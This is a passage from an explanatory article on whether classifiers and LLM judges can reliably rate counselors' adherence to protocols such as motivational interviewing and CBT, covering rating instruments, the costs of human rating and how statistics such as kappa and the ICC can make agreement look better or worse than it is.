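# Whether automated judges can reliably rate adherence to counseling protocols

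## What is a counseling protocol, and how is adherence to it rated?

A counseling protocol is a written account of what a counselor should do and avoid, and sometimes in what order. Some protocols are close to a script. Hettema, Cockrell and colleagues (2018), in *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use*, had clinicians tell certain patients, in set words, that they drank more than is medically safe. Other protocols, such as motivational interviewing (MI), describe a style of conversation and leave the wording to the counselor. In MI, which is used to change behavior such as drinking or smoking, the counselor draws out the client's own reasons to change and refrains from arguing for them. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which treats depression, anxiety and other conditions by working on the thoughts and habits that sustain them, is more structured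 than MI, with an agenda at the start of the session and homework at the end.

*Fidelity* is how far a counselor delivered a treatment as its designers intended. Some researchers call it treatment integrity, as in *Treatment integrity in psychotherapy research* (2007). It has two parts. *Adherence* is whether, or how much, the counselor did what the protocol prescribes and avoided what it rules out. *Competence* is how skillfully the counselor did so, given the particular client and moment. Waltz, Addis and colleagues argue in *Testing the integrity of a psychotherapy protocol* that a trial should check both adherence and competence. Holtrop, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, instead follow a framework that equates measuring fidelity with measuring adherence and treats quality of delivery as a factor that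 may affect it.

Trials need adherence checks because their results are hard to interpret without them. If two treatments produce equal results, they may work equally well, or the counselors may have done much the same thing in both groups. Hettema and colleagues wrote three versions of a short talk about risky drinking, with different amounts of MI in each, so that a later trial could test what the MI contributes. They first had to show that the versions differed when counselors delivered them. Many researchers report no such check. *Noninvasive brain stimulation combined with evidence-based psychotherapy for psychiatric disorders*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found adherence monitoring or competence ratings in three of its studies (10.7%).

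Training programs use ratings to check whether therapists have learned the treatment. In Philadelphia's public mental health system, raters judged 2% of therapists competent in CBT before a training program and 79.6% at its end (Creed, Salama and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*). Ordinary clinics seldom have ratings like these. In a survey of behavioral health workers in Indiana, 125 of 191 said their agency monitored which practices its staff delivered (Marriott, Meyer and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Fidelity Monitoring Practices in Community Behavioral Health Care*). Of those 125, 59% said it used therapists' self-reports, 12% session recordings and 3% live observation. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which self-report overestimated fidelity.

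Developers of counseling chatbots also need to check fidelity, but so far many haven't. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* that only 6 of 15 earlier studies of MI chatbots included any fidelity check. They had ten language models write the counselor's side of MI transcripts, and two trained people rated the results without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The client's lines were fixed, so no client reacted to what a model wrote.

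### Checklists, codes and skill scales

The simplest instrument is a checklist of required steps. Hettema and colleagues' raters marked each step in the protocol yes, no or not applicable, and the score was the proportion of applicable steps that the clinician carried out. Such a checklist records whether a step was done, but not how extensively. Holtrop and colleagues used a finer measure of adherence for a parenting program. Their instrument has 76 items, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("extensively") according to how often and how thoroughly the group leaders covered it.

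For MI the usual instrument is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, which Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014) set out in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*. It combines two quite different tasks. In one, the coder listens to a stretch of the session and gives four *global scores* from 1 to 5, starting from a default of 3:

- Cultivating Change Talk: how actively the counselor encourages the client's own language in favor of change
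- Softening Sustain Talk: how well the counselor avoids dwelling on reasons to stay the same
- Partnership: how far the counselor shares power with the client
- Empathy: how well the counselor grasps the client's point of view, or tries to

These are all-at-once impressions, and Moyers and colleagues do not expect a coder to be able to break them down into parts.

The coder's other task is to count utterances by type. The coder divides the counselor's speech into utterances (complete thoughts) and assigns each at most one code from a list of ten, including Question, Simple Reflection, Complex Reflection, Giving Information, Persuade and Seeking Collaboration. A reflection restates something the client has just said, and it is complex if it adds substantial meaning or emphasis. Some utterances, such as greetings, get no code. Moyers and colleagues ask coders to avoid inference in this task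 where they can, and supply tie-breaking rules for when they can't. A coder who cannot tell whether a reflection is simple or complex records it as simple, and one who cannot decide between Giving Information and Persuade records Giving Information.

Coders calculate summary scores from the counts. The reflection-to-question ratio is all reflections divided by all questions, with a threshold of 1:1 for fair practice and 2:1 for good practice. For the percentage of reflections that are complex, the thresholds are 40% and 50%. Moyers and colleagues say that these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data, although they think there is enough evidence to retain the two for reflections. Coders must know which behavior the client might change before they start, because otherwise they can't tell what counts as talk in favor of change. The MITI is therefore a poor fit for a session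 without a specific behavior to change.

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) grades therapists' skill in CBT. The Beck Institute's form, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6 with written descriptions at the even numbers, for a maximum of 66. The items include Agenda, Guided Discovery (helping clients reach their own conclusions through questions) and Homework. Under the instructions, raters assess the therapist's skill, allowing for how difficult the patient seems. But on several items, a 0 means the therapist didn't do the task at all, such as setting an agenda. A single score therefore covers adherence at the low end and competence above it. A revised scale, the *CTS R* (2022), explicitly combines the two, from 0 for non-adherence to 6 for adherence with very high skill.

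The *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022) partly separates the two. For the agenda item, the rater first answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the therapist checked the client's mood. Meeting all five criteria earns 2 out of 3 points. The last point requires more, such as making sure that the agenda covered everything important to the client. The pass mark is 22 out of 33, an average of 2 per item, so a therapist can pass on the yes-or-no criteria alone. But several of those criteria also require judgment, such as whether the therapist applied a technique in a way likely to help a motivated client.

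### One exchange, rated three ways

An invented conversation shows what these instruments require of a rater. A woman has come to a clinic because her husband worries about her drinking. The counselor asks, "Is it okay with you if we start with the wine in the evenings, or is something else more pressing?" She says that's fine; her husband thinks it's a problem, and she isn't sure it is. The counselor says, "You're not sure it is. How much do you have on an ordinary weeknight?" She answers that she has two or three glasses. If she skips the wine, she lies awake thinking she has forgotten something at work, but lately she wakes at four and then snaps at the kids.

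"The wine eases your worry at night," a counselor tells a client, "but it leaves you with less energy for your kids in the morning." The client says yes, she hates that part. "Alcohol tends to disrupt sleep in the second half of the night," the counselor says. "You'd do better not to drink on weeknights. Try it until we meet again, and write down when you wake." "I could try, I guess," the client says.

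A rater could score this session against a six-step checklist. The counselor asked permission to discuss alcohol, asked how much the client drank, gave information, and agreed with the client on something to do before the next visit. The counselor did not ask what the client thought of the information. The sixth step, for clients who refuse to change, does not apply. The counselor therefore completed four of the five applicable steps, for a score of 80%. A stricter rater might not count "I could try, I guess" as agreement, which would lower the score to 60%.

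A MITI coder would record Seeking Collaboration for the opening, then a simple reflection and a question, then a complex reflection, then Giving Information and Persuade. The ratio of reflections to questions is 2:1, and half the reflections are complex. Both figures meet the threshold for good practice, even though the conversation ends with the counselor giving instructions. In a conversation this short, both figures also depend heavily on single coding decisions. Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to count a reflection that merely leads into a question, so a coder who heard "You're not sure it is" as a lead-in would get a ratio of 1:1, which meets only the threshold for "fair". One such decision matters much less over a longer recording.

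If the clinic had intended the session as CBT, the agenda, which was brief but specific and agreed, might score a 4. The client volunteered a thought that keeps her awake, but the counselor never examined it. The table compares some of these judgments. The MITI global score is for a hypothetical longer session in the same style, because Moyers and colleagues advise coding only behavior counts for very short sessions.

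| What the rater decides | Instrument | Plausible rating | Inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the counselor ask permission to discuss alcohol? | Checklist | Yes | Little: the words settle it |
| Did the two settle on a step to try? | Checklist | Yes, barely | Some: her answer may be assent or politeness |
| How many questions did the counselor ask about the drinking? | MITI count | 1 | Little |
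| Did the remark about the kids add meaning? | MITI count | Complex Reflection | Some: the rater compares it with what she said |
| Did the opening permission still cover the advice? | MITI count | No, so Persuade | Some: permission can last for several minutes |
| How far did the counselor share power? | MITI Partnership | 3 of 5 | Much: it depends on the whole session |
| Did the counselor help her reach her own conclusions? | CTRS Guided Discovery | 2 of 6 | Much: the rater weighs persuasion against support |
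| Did the counselor work on the thoughts that matter most? | CTRS Key Cognitions | 1 of 6 | Much: the rater needs a theory of why she drinks |

The type of instrument only loosely predicts how much a rater has to infer. A checklist can contain a hard item, and the MITI's counts include some borderline cases. The last rows are difficult because the rater has to picture what a better counselor would have done with this client.

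### How people do the rating, and what it costs

Human raters work from recordings and usually rate only a sample. Moyers and colleagues recommend a random 20-minute segment because they found that coders struggled to stay attentive and form a global judgment with longer ones. Trial teams also sample whole sessions. In the plan for *Individual psychotherapy for cluster-C personality disorders*, independent judges rate a random 20% of recordings without knowing which treatment they are hearing. Hettema and colleagues could not hide the treatment from their raters because the content of each session revealed it.

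Raters then need training. For an earlier version of the MITI, coders generally need more than 40 hours of initial training and probably weekly group practice afterwards, according to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*. Holtrop and colleagues spent 15 weeks on the first stage of training, which included readings, instruction and practice videos. Each trainee then rated two sessions a week until they had rated at least six and reached a set level of agreement with a lead rater. One trainee never met this standard, and the team excluded that person's ratings.

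A second person scores some of the same sessions to check whether the ratings depend on who makes them, which is called double coding. Hettema and colleagues did this for 9 of 45 sessions. In the trial plan *M.I.C.E*, one expert rates 10% of sessions and an outside expert re-rates a tenth of those, or 1% of all sessions. Teams may also repeat the check during a study in case a rater's standards have shifted.

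Rating sessions this way takes a lot of time and money. In Holtrop and colleagues' study, a rater needed 105 minutes on average for one session, and rating all 184 sessions took 380 hours, not counting reliability training. That is about two hours per session, presumably because some had more than one rater. Creed and colleagues put the cost of a CTRS rating at $100 to $125, more than the clinic receives for the session. They expect their planned trial of automated feedback to include 18,750 sessions, and at that price human ratings of all of them would cost roughly $1.9 to $2.3 million.

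### Two kinds of automated judge

An automated judge is software that assigns fidelity ratings to a session. The older kind is a classifier, a statistical model that learns from sessions people have already rated. In *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy* (2014), Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues trained one on transcripts of 148 MI sessions, about a million words, in which human coders had labeled each utterance. The model learned which words and short phrases tend to accompany each code. For example, "sounds like" indicated a reflection and "what do you" indicated an open question. Separate word lists accounted for the vocabulary of each study, so that "birthday", common in a project on twenty-first-birthday drinking, would not count as evidence of a counseling skill. Atkins and colleagues then tested the model on sessions that were not used to train it.

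Newer classifiers use neural networks and more data. Creed and colleagues describe one for CBT that the company Lyssn built from 2,494 sessions with CTRS ratings, using a separate model for each of the 11 items. Newer classifiers still depend on labels. About three-quarters of Atkins and colleagues' sessions had a single coder, whose habits became the standard for those sessions. When three coders had worked on a session and disagreed about a turn, the training procedure counted every code they had assigned as correct.

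The second kind, the LLM judge, is a large language model, a general-purpose system trained on vast amounts of text to follow written instructions. The developer gives it a transcript and a rubric and asks for ratings, often with reasons. It needs no labeled sessions to start, though the developer may add a few worked examples, and changing the standard can be as easy as editing the rubric. But nobody has fitted the model to a particular group of expert raters, so where the rubric is vague, its ratings depend on the general meaning of a word like "empathy" that it learned in training.

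The counselor's remark about the wine and the kids contains none of the stock phrases that mark a reflection, so a model that relies on such phrases has little basis for classifying it. An LLM judge can instead apply the definition and compare the remark with what the client had just said. But if the developer leaves out the rule that doubtful cases count as simple reflections, the LLM judge may code them differently from a trained coder.

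A judge of either kind that reads only a transcript also misses tone of voice. Moyers and colleagues mark some of their examples as "probably" confrontation and tell the coder to listen for tone, and the top CTRS score for understanding the patient depends partly on the therapist's non-verbal responses. A reader can't tell from a transcript alone whether "You'd do better to keep weeknights dry" was a warm suggestion or a reprimand.

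## How is agreement between raters measured?

Suppose an expert gives a session 4 out of 6 for setting an agenda, and an LLM judge gives it 5. A researcher can correct the judge's scores by subtracting a point if they are one point too high on every session, but not if they are a point too high on some sessions and a point too low on others. Researchers use several statistics to summarize such differences, and the same ratings can look excellent on one statistic and poor on another.

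All of these statistics compare different raters on the same sessions. Running one judge twice on a transcript shows only whether the judge repeats its own scores. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, pointed out that three raters could each repeat their own scores and still disagree completely with one another. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, explains that even coders who give very similar scores may be using an instrument that doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

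### Percent agreement and kappa

For categories, such as the MITI's codes for utterances, the simplest statistic is percent agreement:

percent agreement = 100 × number of matching codes / number of utterances

Percent agreement shows how often two raters match, but some matches happen by chance. In an example from Hallgren, two coders label people as depressed or not depressed at random. If each labels half the people depressed, they will match about 50% of the time. If each labels only 10% depressed, they will match 82% of the time. In a similar example from the University of York's teaching notes, *Cohen's Kappa*, observer A agrees with observers B and C equally often, 80% of the time, even though C answered "no" to everything.

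Many published agreement rates are hard to interpret because they don't account for agreement by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement rate of 0.83 between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. That rate could be very good or close to chance, depending on how the cases were distributed. In a study where 90% of cases fell into one of two categories, two raters guessing in those proportions would reach 0.82.

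With numerical scores, percent agreement also depends on what counts as a match. Tinsley and Weiss give a hypothetical example in which three raters score ten counselors' empathy on a nine-point scale. The raters give one counselor identical scores, come within one point of each other on seven, and come within two points on all ten. Agreement is therefore 10%, 70% or 100%, depending on how a match is defined.

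Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the York example, kappa is 0.37 for A and B, and 0 for A and the observer who always answered "no".

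Kappa can be low even when raters agree often, if one category is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 counselor utterances for a respectful tone. Both mark it present in 90, only the first marks it absent in five, and only the second marks it absent in the other five. They agree on 90% of utterances. Each rater marked 95 as respectful, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

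Both figures are correct. Someone who wants to know how many utterances will get the same mark can use the 90%. But a supervisor looking for disrespectful remarks would get two lists of five, with no remark on both, so the ratings are useless for that purpose. Adherence ratings often involve rare events like these, such as a counselor confronting a client, and high percent agreement on a rare event is weak evidence that raters can spot it.

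Even accurate raters can get a low kappa when the behavior they are rating is rare. The University of York notes give a formula for the kappa expected from two raters who are each right a fixed share of the time, on the strong assumption that their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the true answer. For raters who are right 95% of the time, the expected kappa is 0.81 when the behavior occurs in half of all utterances, 0.45 when it occurs in 5%, and 0.14 when it occurs in 1%. A team can therefore raise its kappa without improving its raters' accuracy by testing them on sessions in which the rare behavior is unusually common.

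In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) handled rare behaviors by having raters first record whether a chatbot's reply contained a behavior, and only then how strong it was. This separates missing a behavior from misjudging its strength, but kappa for a yes-or-no code still shrinks when "yes" is rare. The most helpful thing a paper can report alongside kappa is the table of counts, which shows whether the raters ever agreed on the rare category.

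Some studies report Krippendorff's alpha instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. According to Hallgren, it works for categories and numerical scores, and handles missing ratings better than kappa or the ICC.

### Correlation and the two kinds of ICC

For scores, many studies of LLM judges report Pearson's correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for the expert's scores, y for the judge's, and a bar for an average, the formula is:

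r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation uses each score's distance from that rater's own average, so a constant difference between raters doesn't affect it. If experts give five sessions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though the judge scored every session one point higher than the experts did.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates the share of variance in the ratings that reflects real differences between sessions. Its versions differ in what they treat as error, and some count a constant difference between raters. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, distinguish two main types. A *consistency* ICC measures how closely one rater's score equals the other's plus a constant (y = x + c), while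 an *absolute-agreement* ICC measures how closely the two scores equal each other (y = x). "Consistency" here means that two raters rank and space sessions alike, not that one judge gives the same score when it rates a session again.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health*, used both kinds to compare LLM judges with clinical experts. For a single rater, the formulas are:

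consistency ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute-agreement ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSC − MSE))

Here n is the number of sessions and k is the number of raters. The other terms are mean squares, which measure variation. MSR reflects differences between sessions, MSC reflects differences between the raters' averages, and MSE reflects the remaining variation. The last part of the second formula lowers the agreement score when a rater generally scores higher or lower than the others.

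In the example, MSR is 5, MSC is 2.5, and MSE is 0 because the judge is exactly one point high every time. The consistency ICC is 5/5, or 1.0. The absolute-agreement ICC is 5 / (5 + 2/5 × 2.5), which is 5/6, or 0.83.

The table adds two more invented judges. In every row the experts' scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Judge's scores | Exact matches | Correlation | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Average error |
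|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 (always one point high) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 (generous to weak sessions) | 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 (swaps neighboring sessions) | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.8 |

The second judge uses only the upper part of the scale. Its scores still fall on a straight line, so its correlation is perfect, but both ICCs drop. The first and third judges have the same absolute-agreement ICC for different reasons. The first judge's scores are all one point too high, so subtracting a point from each would make its agreement perfect. The third judge puts some sessions in the wrong order, which an adjustment like that can't fix.

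The appropriate ICC depends on how the scores will be used. A researcher who wants to know whether more adherent counselors get better results needs only the order and spacing of the sessions' scores, so consistency may be enough. A training program with a pass mark needs absolute agreement. On the 11-item CTRS, a judge that scores every item one point too high adds 11 points to a total out of 66, which could pass many therapists whom experts would fail. A trial that uses human raters at one clinic and an automated judge at another also needs absolute agreement.

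The versions of the ICC can give very different values for the same ratings. In another set of invented empathy ratings from Tinsley and Weiss, three raters order ten counselors identically but score them two points apart from one another. The ICC is 1.00 if the differences between raters don't count as error, and 0.18 if they do, under the older formula that the paper uses. The absolute-agreement formula above gives 0.36 for the same 30 ratings.

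Neither kind of ICC shows which rater gave higher scores. Badawi and colleagues therefore also report the average signed difference between the judge's and expert's scores, which shows whether the judge was more lenient.

Studies with ordered categories often use weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Its value depends heavily on the weights. In an example from the University of York notes, a doctor and a health visitor rated the health of 366 people from poor to excellent. Plain kappa is 0.13, but weighted kappa is 0.23 if the penalty is proportional to the distance between ratings and 0.35 if it is proportional to the square of that distance. With squared weights, weighted kappa behaves much like an absolute-agreement ICC, and it is 0.80 for the judge that is always one point high.

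### Why the mix of sessions changes the result

An ICC describes a set of raters on a particular set of sessions. Its basic form makes this clear:

ICC = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + error variance)

A session's true score is the one it would get without any rating error. Suppose the error variance is 0.25, so that ratings typically miss the true score by about half a point. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, their variance is 2.25 and the ICC is 2.25/2.50, or 0.90. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the ICC is 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, but the sessions in the second are more alike, so the same errors account for a larger share of the variance in ratings.

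Raters who give similar scores can still get a low intraclass correlation (ICC) if the therapists they rate differ little. In Hallgren's example, coders rating empathy agree well on therapists at a community clinic, where scores run from 1 to 5, but may get a low ICC at a university clinic, where the therapists are all highly trained and score 4 or 5. In a more extreme example from Tinsley and Weiss, the raters' scores for each of ten counselors were always within two points of each other, but the ICC is just below zero because nearly all the variation in the ratings is disagreement.

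A low ICC in a group of similar sessions therefore means that the scores can't be used to tell those sessions apart, which is a problem if someone wants to rank them, but it doesn't prove that the rating was bad. Conversely, researchers can raise an ICC by choosing very different sessions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people with LLM judges on 300 text samples, chosen partly to cover low, middle and high scores, and notes that the wider range raises the agreement figures.

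Pooling different rubric items has a similar effect. For example, an expert and a judge might rate four sessions on two items, and the researcher might treat the eight pairs of scores as if they came from eight sessions.

| Item | Expert's scores | Judge's scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Homework | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Both items pooled | all eight | all eight | 0.90 |

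On each item, the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's is 0, yet the pooled correlation and the consistency ICC are both 0.90. The judge has detected only that these counselors do better on understanding than on homework, which it could detect without reading the sessions closely. The expert's session totals are 5, 5, 7 and 7, while the judge's are 5, 7, 5 and 7, and the correlation between them is also 0.

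Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in real data. An LLM judge scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variance in both sets of scores came from differences between prompts. When the judge picked the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have made over random choice.

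Pooling different kinds of items can also raise a correlation by widening the spread of scores. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three LLM judges scored whether pairs of records referred to the same thing. Their scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores across all pairs, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the pairs that matched. People had given all the matching pairs high scores, which left almost no differences for the judges to track. According to the paper, this lack of spread lowers the correlation, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that the judges failed.

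### Averages, and the limit set by the experts

Averaging several raters cancels out some of their individual errors. If one rater's reliability is R, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

reliability of the mean = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Averaging scores from more raters raises reliability even if no individual rater improves. If a single rater's reliability is 0.50, the mean of two raters has a reliability of 0.67, the mean of four reaches 0.80 and the mean of 16 reaches 0.94. For nine people who rated the same 300 texts, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters and an ICC of 0.996 for the mean of all nine.

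A judge can appear to outperform human experts when a study correlates its ratings with a panel's mean. If 16 experts and a judge each have a reliability of 0.50, the judge's expected correlation with any single expert is 0.50, the same as between two experts. Its expected correlation with the mean of the 16 is about 0.69. A paper could report 0.69 for the judge beside 0.50 for pairs of experts, and a reader might conclude that the judge is better than the experts, when it is exactly as good as one of them. A fairer baseline is each expert's correlation with the mean of the others, which *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses.

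Averaging over the things rated also raises agreement. In the study of 25 language models, the correlation between people and LLM judges on individual texts ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Agreement rose substantially once the researchers averaged the ratings of each model's texts. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating any ICC, to reduce noise. Averaging is reasonable for deciding which chatbot is better overall, but the resulting figures provide little evidence about whether the judge can be trusted with a single conversation, which a supervisor giving feedback on one session needs to know.

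Errors in the experts' ratings also limit how well any judge can appear to do. If the two raters' errors are independent, then:

highest expected correlation = √(judge's reliability × expert's reliability)

Suppose one expert's reliability is 0.59, and a perfect judge reports every session's true score. The judge's reliability is 1, so its expected correlation with the expert is √0.59, or about 0.77. The correlation is below 1 only because of the expert's errors. The consistency ICC between them would be slightly lower, about 0.74, because the expert's scores also vary more than the true scores.

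The same formula can be reversed to estimate a judge's correlation with the true scores. A judge whose correlation with this expert is 0.60 would have an estimated correlation of 0.60/0.77, or about 0.78. Such corrections are only as good as the reliability estimate, which ideally comes from the same sessions.

A judge can also exceed the limit. This may be luck in a small sample, or the judge may share the expert's errors, which breaks the formula's assumption. If an expert consistently underrates quiet counselors, a classifier trained on that expert's ratings may do so too, which raises its correlation with the expert without making it more accurate. This could happen with Atkins and colleagues' classifier, which was trained mostly on ratings from single coders.

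### What to ask of a reported coefficient

The meaning of an intraclass correlation (ICC) depends on which form was calculated. "ICC = 0.85" could refer to one rater or to a panel's mean, and it may or may not count differences in raters' leniency as error. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) sets out six forms, while Koo and Li list ten and ask researchers to state which they used, including whether the result is meant to apply to other raters or only to those in the study. For an LLM judge, the cautious reading is that the result holds only for that model with that prompt, so a new version needs a new test.

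Researchers may count a session, a rubric item, an utterance or a chatbot's average as one case, and a large number of utterances can come from very few counselors. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) recommends specifying both the people or things rated and the kind of rater. With that information, a reader can assess whether the sessions varied about as much as those in the clinic where the automated judge will be used. Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied cases and three raters. Varied cases make the estimate more stable, but if the clinic's own sessions are all fairly similar, a very varied test set will make the judge look better than it will be in use.

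Even with 30 cases, an ICC estimate can be quite uncertain. In one of Koo and Li's examples, three raters and 30 subjects produce an ICC of 0.93 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 0.97. Such an interval is more informative than a verbal label, because labels differ between scales. Koo and Li call an ICC of 0.62 "moderate" and one of 0.45 "poor", but on another common scale, which Hallgren quotes, the same values are "good" and "fair".

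Wasserman, Levy and Loken (2009), in *Generalizability theory in psychotherapy research*, point out that an ordinary ICC covers only the differences between raters. Scores also vary between sessions and between items, so two raters may agree perfectly about a session that was nothing like the counselor's usual work. They recommend estimating all three sources of variation together, which shows whether a study would gain more from extra raters or from extra sessions.

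If the scores are used to decide pass or fail, the reader also needs a measure of agreement on that decision, because a judge may rank answers well and still pass or fail many of them wrongly. *BenGER* (2026), which tests LLM judges on German legal exams, reports correlation, the average size of the judge's errors, and kappa for pass or fail, on the grounds that each can reveal a fault the others miss.

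An agreement coefficient for an automated judge means little without the same coefficient for two people who rated the same material. *BenGER* treats agreement among its human graders as the upper limit for the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge human-like only if its average kappa with people falls within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people, which was 0.80. Human raters agree that closely on few counseling instruments.

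## How well do trained human raters agree?

Published agreement figures for trained raters of CBT sessions range from high to zero. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) quotes ICCs for the CTRS of 0.59, from a 1986 evaluation of the scale, and 0.84, from a 2016 report on the CBT training program in Philadelphia. A German paper from 2025, *Die Erfassung therapeutischer Gesprächsführungskompetenzen von Studierenden*, found much lower agreement. Two groups of raters used an adapted CTRS to score 20-minute role plays by 82 students, and the ICC was 0.48 in one group and 0.00 in the other. The type of ICC used ignores differences in leniency, so the raters in the second group did not rank the students consistently. The paper concludes that its results on the students' skills should not be interpreted.

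*Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* (Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson, 2019) cites a review of 20 studies that used the CTRS or a variant of it, with ICCs ranging from 0.40 to 0.98 and a median of 0.65. *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?* (Kühne, Meister and colleagues, 2019) combined 20 studies that used the CTRS or other scales, and found an average ICC of 0.82 and a range from 0.42 to 0.97. This average mixes different forms of the ICC, and at least some of them give the reliability of two raters' mean score. If 0.82 were the reliability of such a mean, a single rater's would be about 0.69, close to the other review's median.

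There is less evidence for MI. The one MI study in Kühne and colleagues' analysis tested a German version of the MITI and found an ICC of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.73). That figure averages two parts of the instrument, and the study is five years older than the current MITI 4, so it is a poor guide to how well coders agree on Partnership or complex reflections today. Agreement can also vary widely between items even when the average score is reliable. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, raters scored 68 recordings, and the ICC was 0.84 for the mean competence score but ranged from 0.60 to 0.92 for single items. A single figure for the whole MITI would be even harder to interpret because the instrument combines global impressions with counts of utterances.

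### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the spread in scores comes from differences between the sessions. The Philadelphia recordings that Goldberg and colleagues analyzed came from every stage of the program, starting before the first workshop. The average total score was 19.9 out of 66 before training and 38.8 at follow-up. The standard deviation was 11.1 points across all the recordings and 7.0 among those from before training.

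If the ICC of 0.84 describes a single rater and holds for these recordings, the raters' errors would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Errors of that size among the pre-training recordings alone would produce an ICC of about 0.60, almost the same as the 1986 figure of 0.59. So the gap between the 1986 figure and 0.84 doesn't necessarily mean that one set of raters was more accurate. The 1986 figure is also imprecise because, according to Kühne and colleagues, it rests on only ten recordings.

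Comparisons within a single study are more informative because fewer things vary at once. The table includes two that Roth and colleagues cite, one from a depression trial and one from an evaluation of trainees. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions* reports rater agreement at five points in a course of CBT, and the table shows the lowest and highest values. *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* tests a four-item scale.

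| What differed | Lower ICC | Higher ICC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an outside expert joined the in-house raters | 0.47 (joined) | 0.94 (did not) | Roth and colleagues |
| When in their training the therapists made the recordings | 0.47 (early) | 0.71 (late) | Roth and colleagues |
| Which therapy session the raters scored | 0.51 (13th) | 0.74 (5th) | *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions* |
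| Whether the ICC is for one rater or the raters' mean | 0.76 (one) | 0.90 (mean) | *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* |

On the four-item scale, the figures for the 5th and 13th sessions are for the mean of two raters. Calculated from the same ratings, the figures for a single rater would be about 0.59 and 0.34.

The largest drop was in the depression trial. Two in-house raters had an ICC of 0.94, and adding one outsider halved it, even though all three were experts who had helped develop CBT and trained others in it. Roth and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which two outside experts and an internal rater had ICCs between 0.01 and 0.08. Raters who work together discuss their disagreements and settle on shared conventions, many of which probably aren't in any manual. A high ICC within a team shows that its members have learned its conventions, but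 another team could reach 0.94 with different ones.

Before the Philadelphia program's 31 doctoral-level raters could start, each had to score five recordings in a row within one point of a reference score on every item, and agree with the reference on whether the total reached the pass mark of 40. They then met regularly to score the same recording separately, explain their scores and settle on a consensus. The 0.84 figure comes from raters who had done all of this, so a clinic that gives the same scale to two experienced therapists without similar preparation shouldn't expect to match it.

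### What happens when experts rate independently

Roth and colleagues tested how well experts agree without such intensive coordination. Their six raters were clinical psychologists and accredited CBT therapists who taught on a one-year CBT course and routinely marked trainees' recordings. They already met once a year to keep their scoring consistent. Each independently scored the same 25 sessions by 14 trainees on the CTS-R, a revised version of the CTRS.

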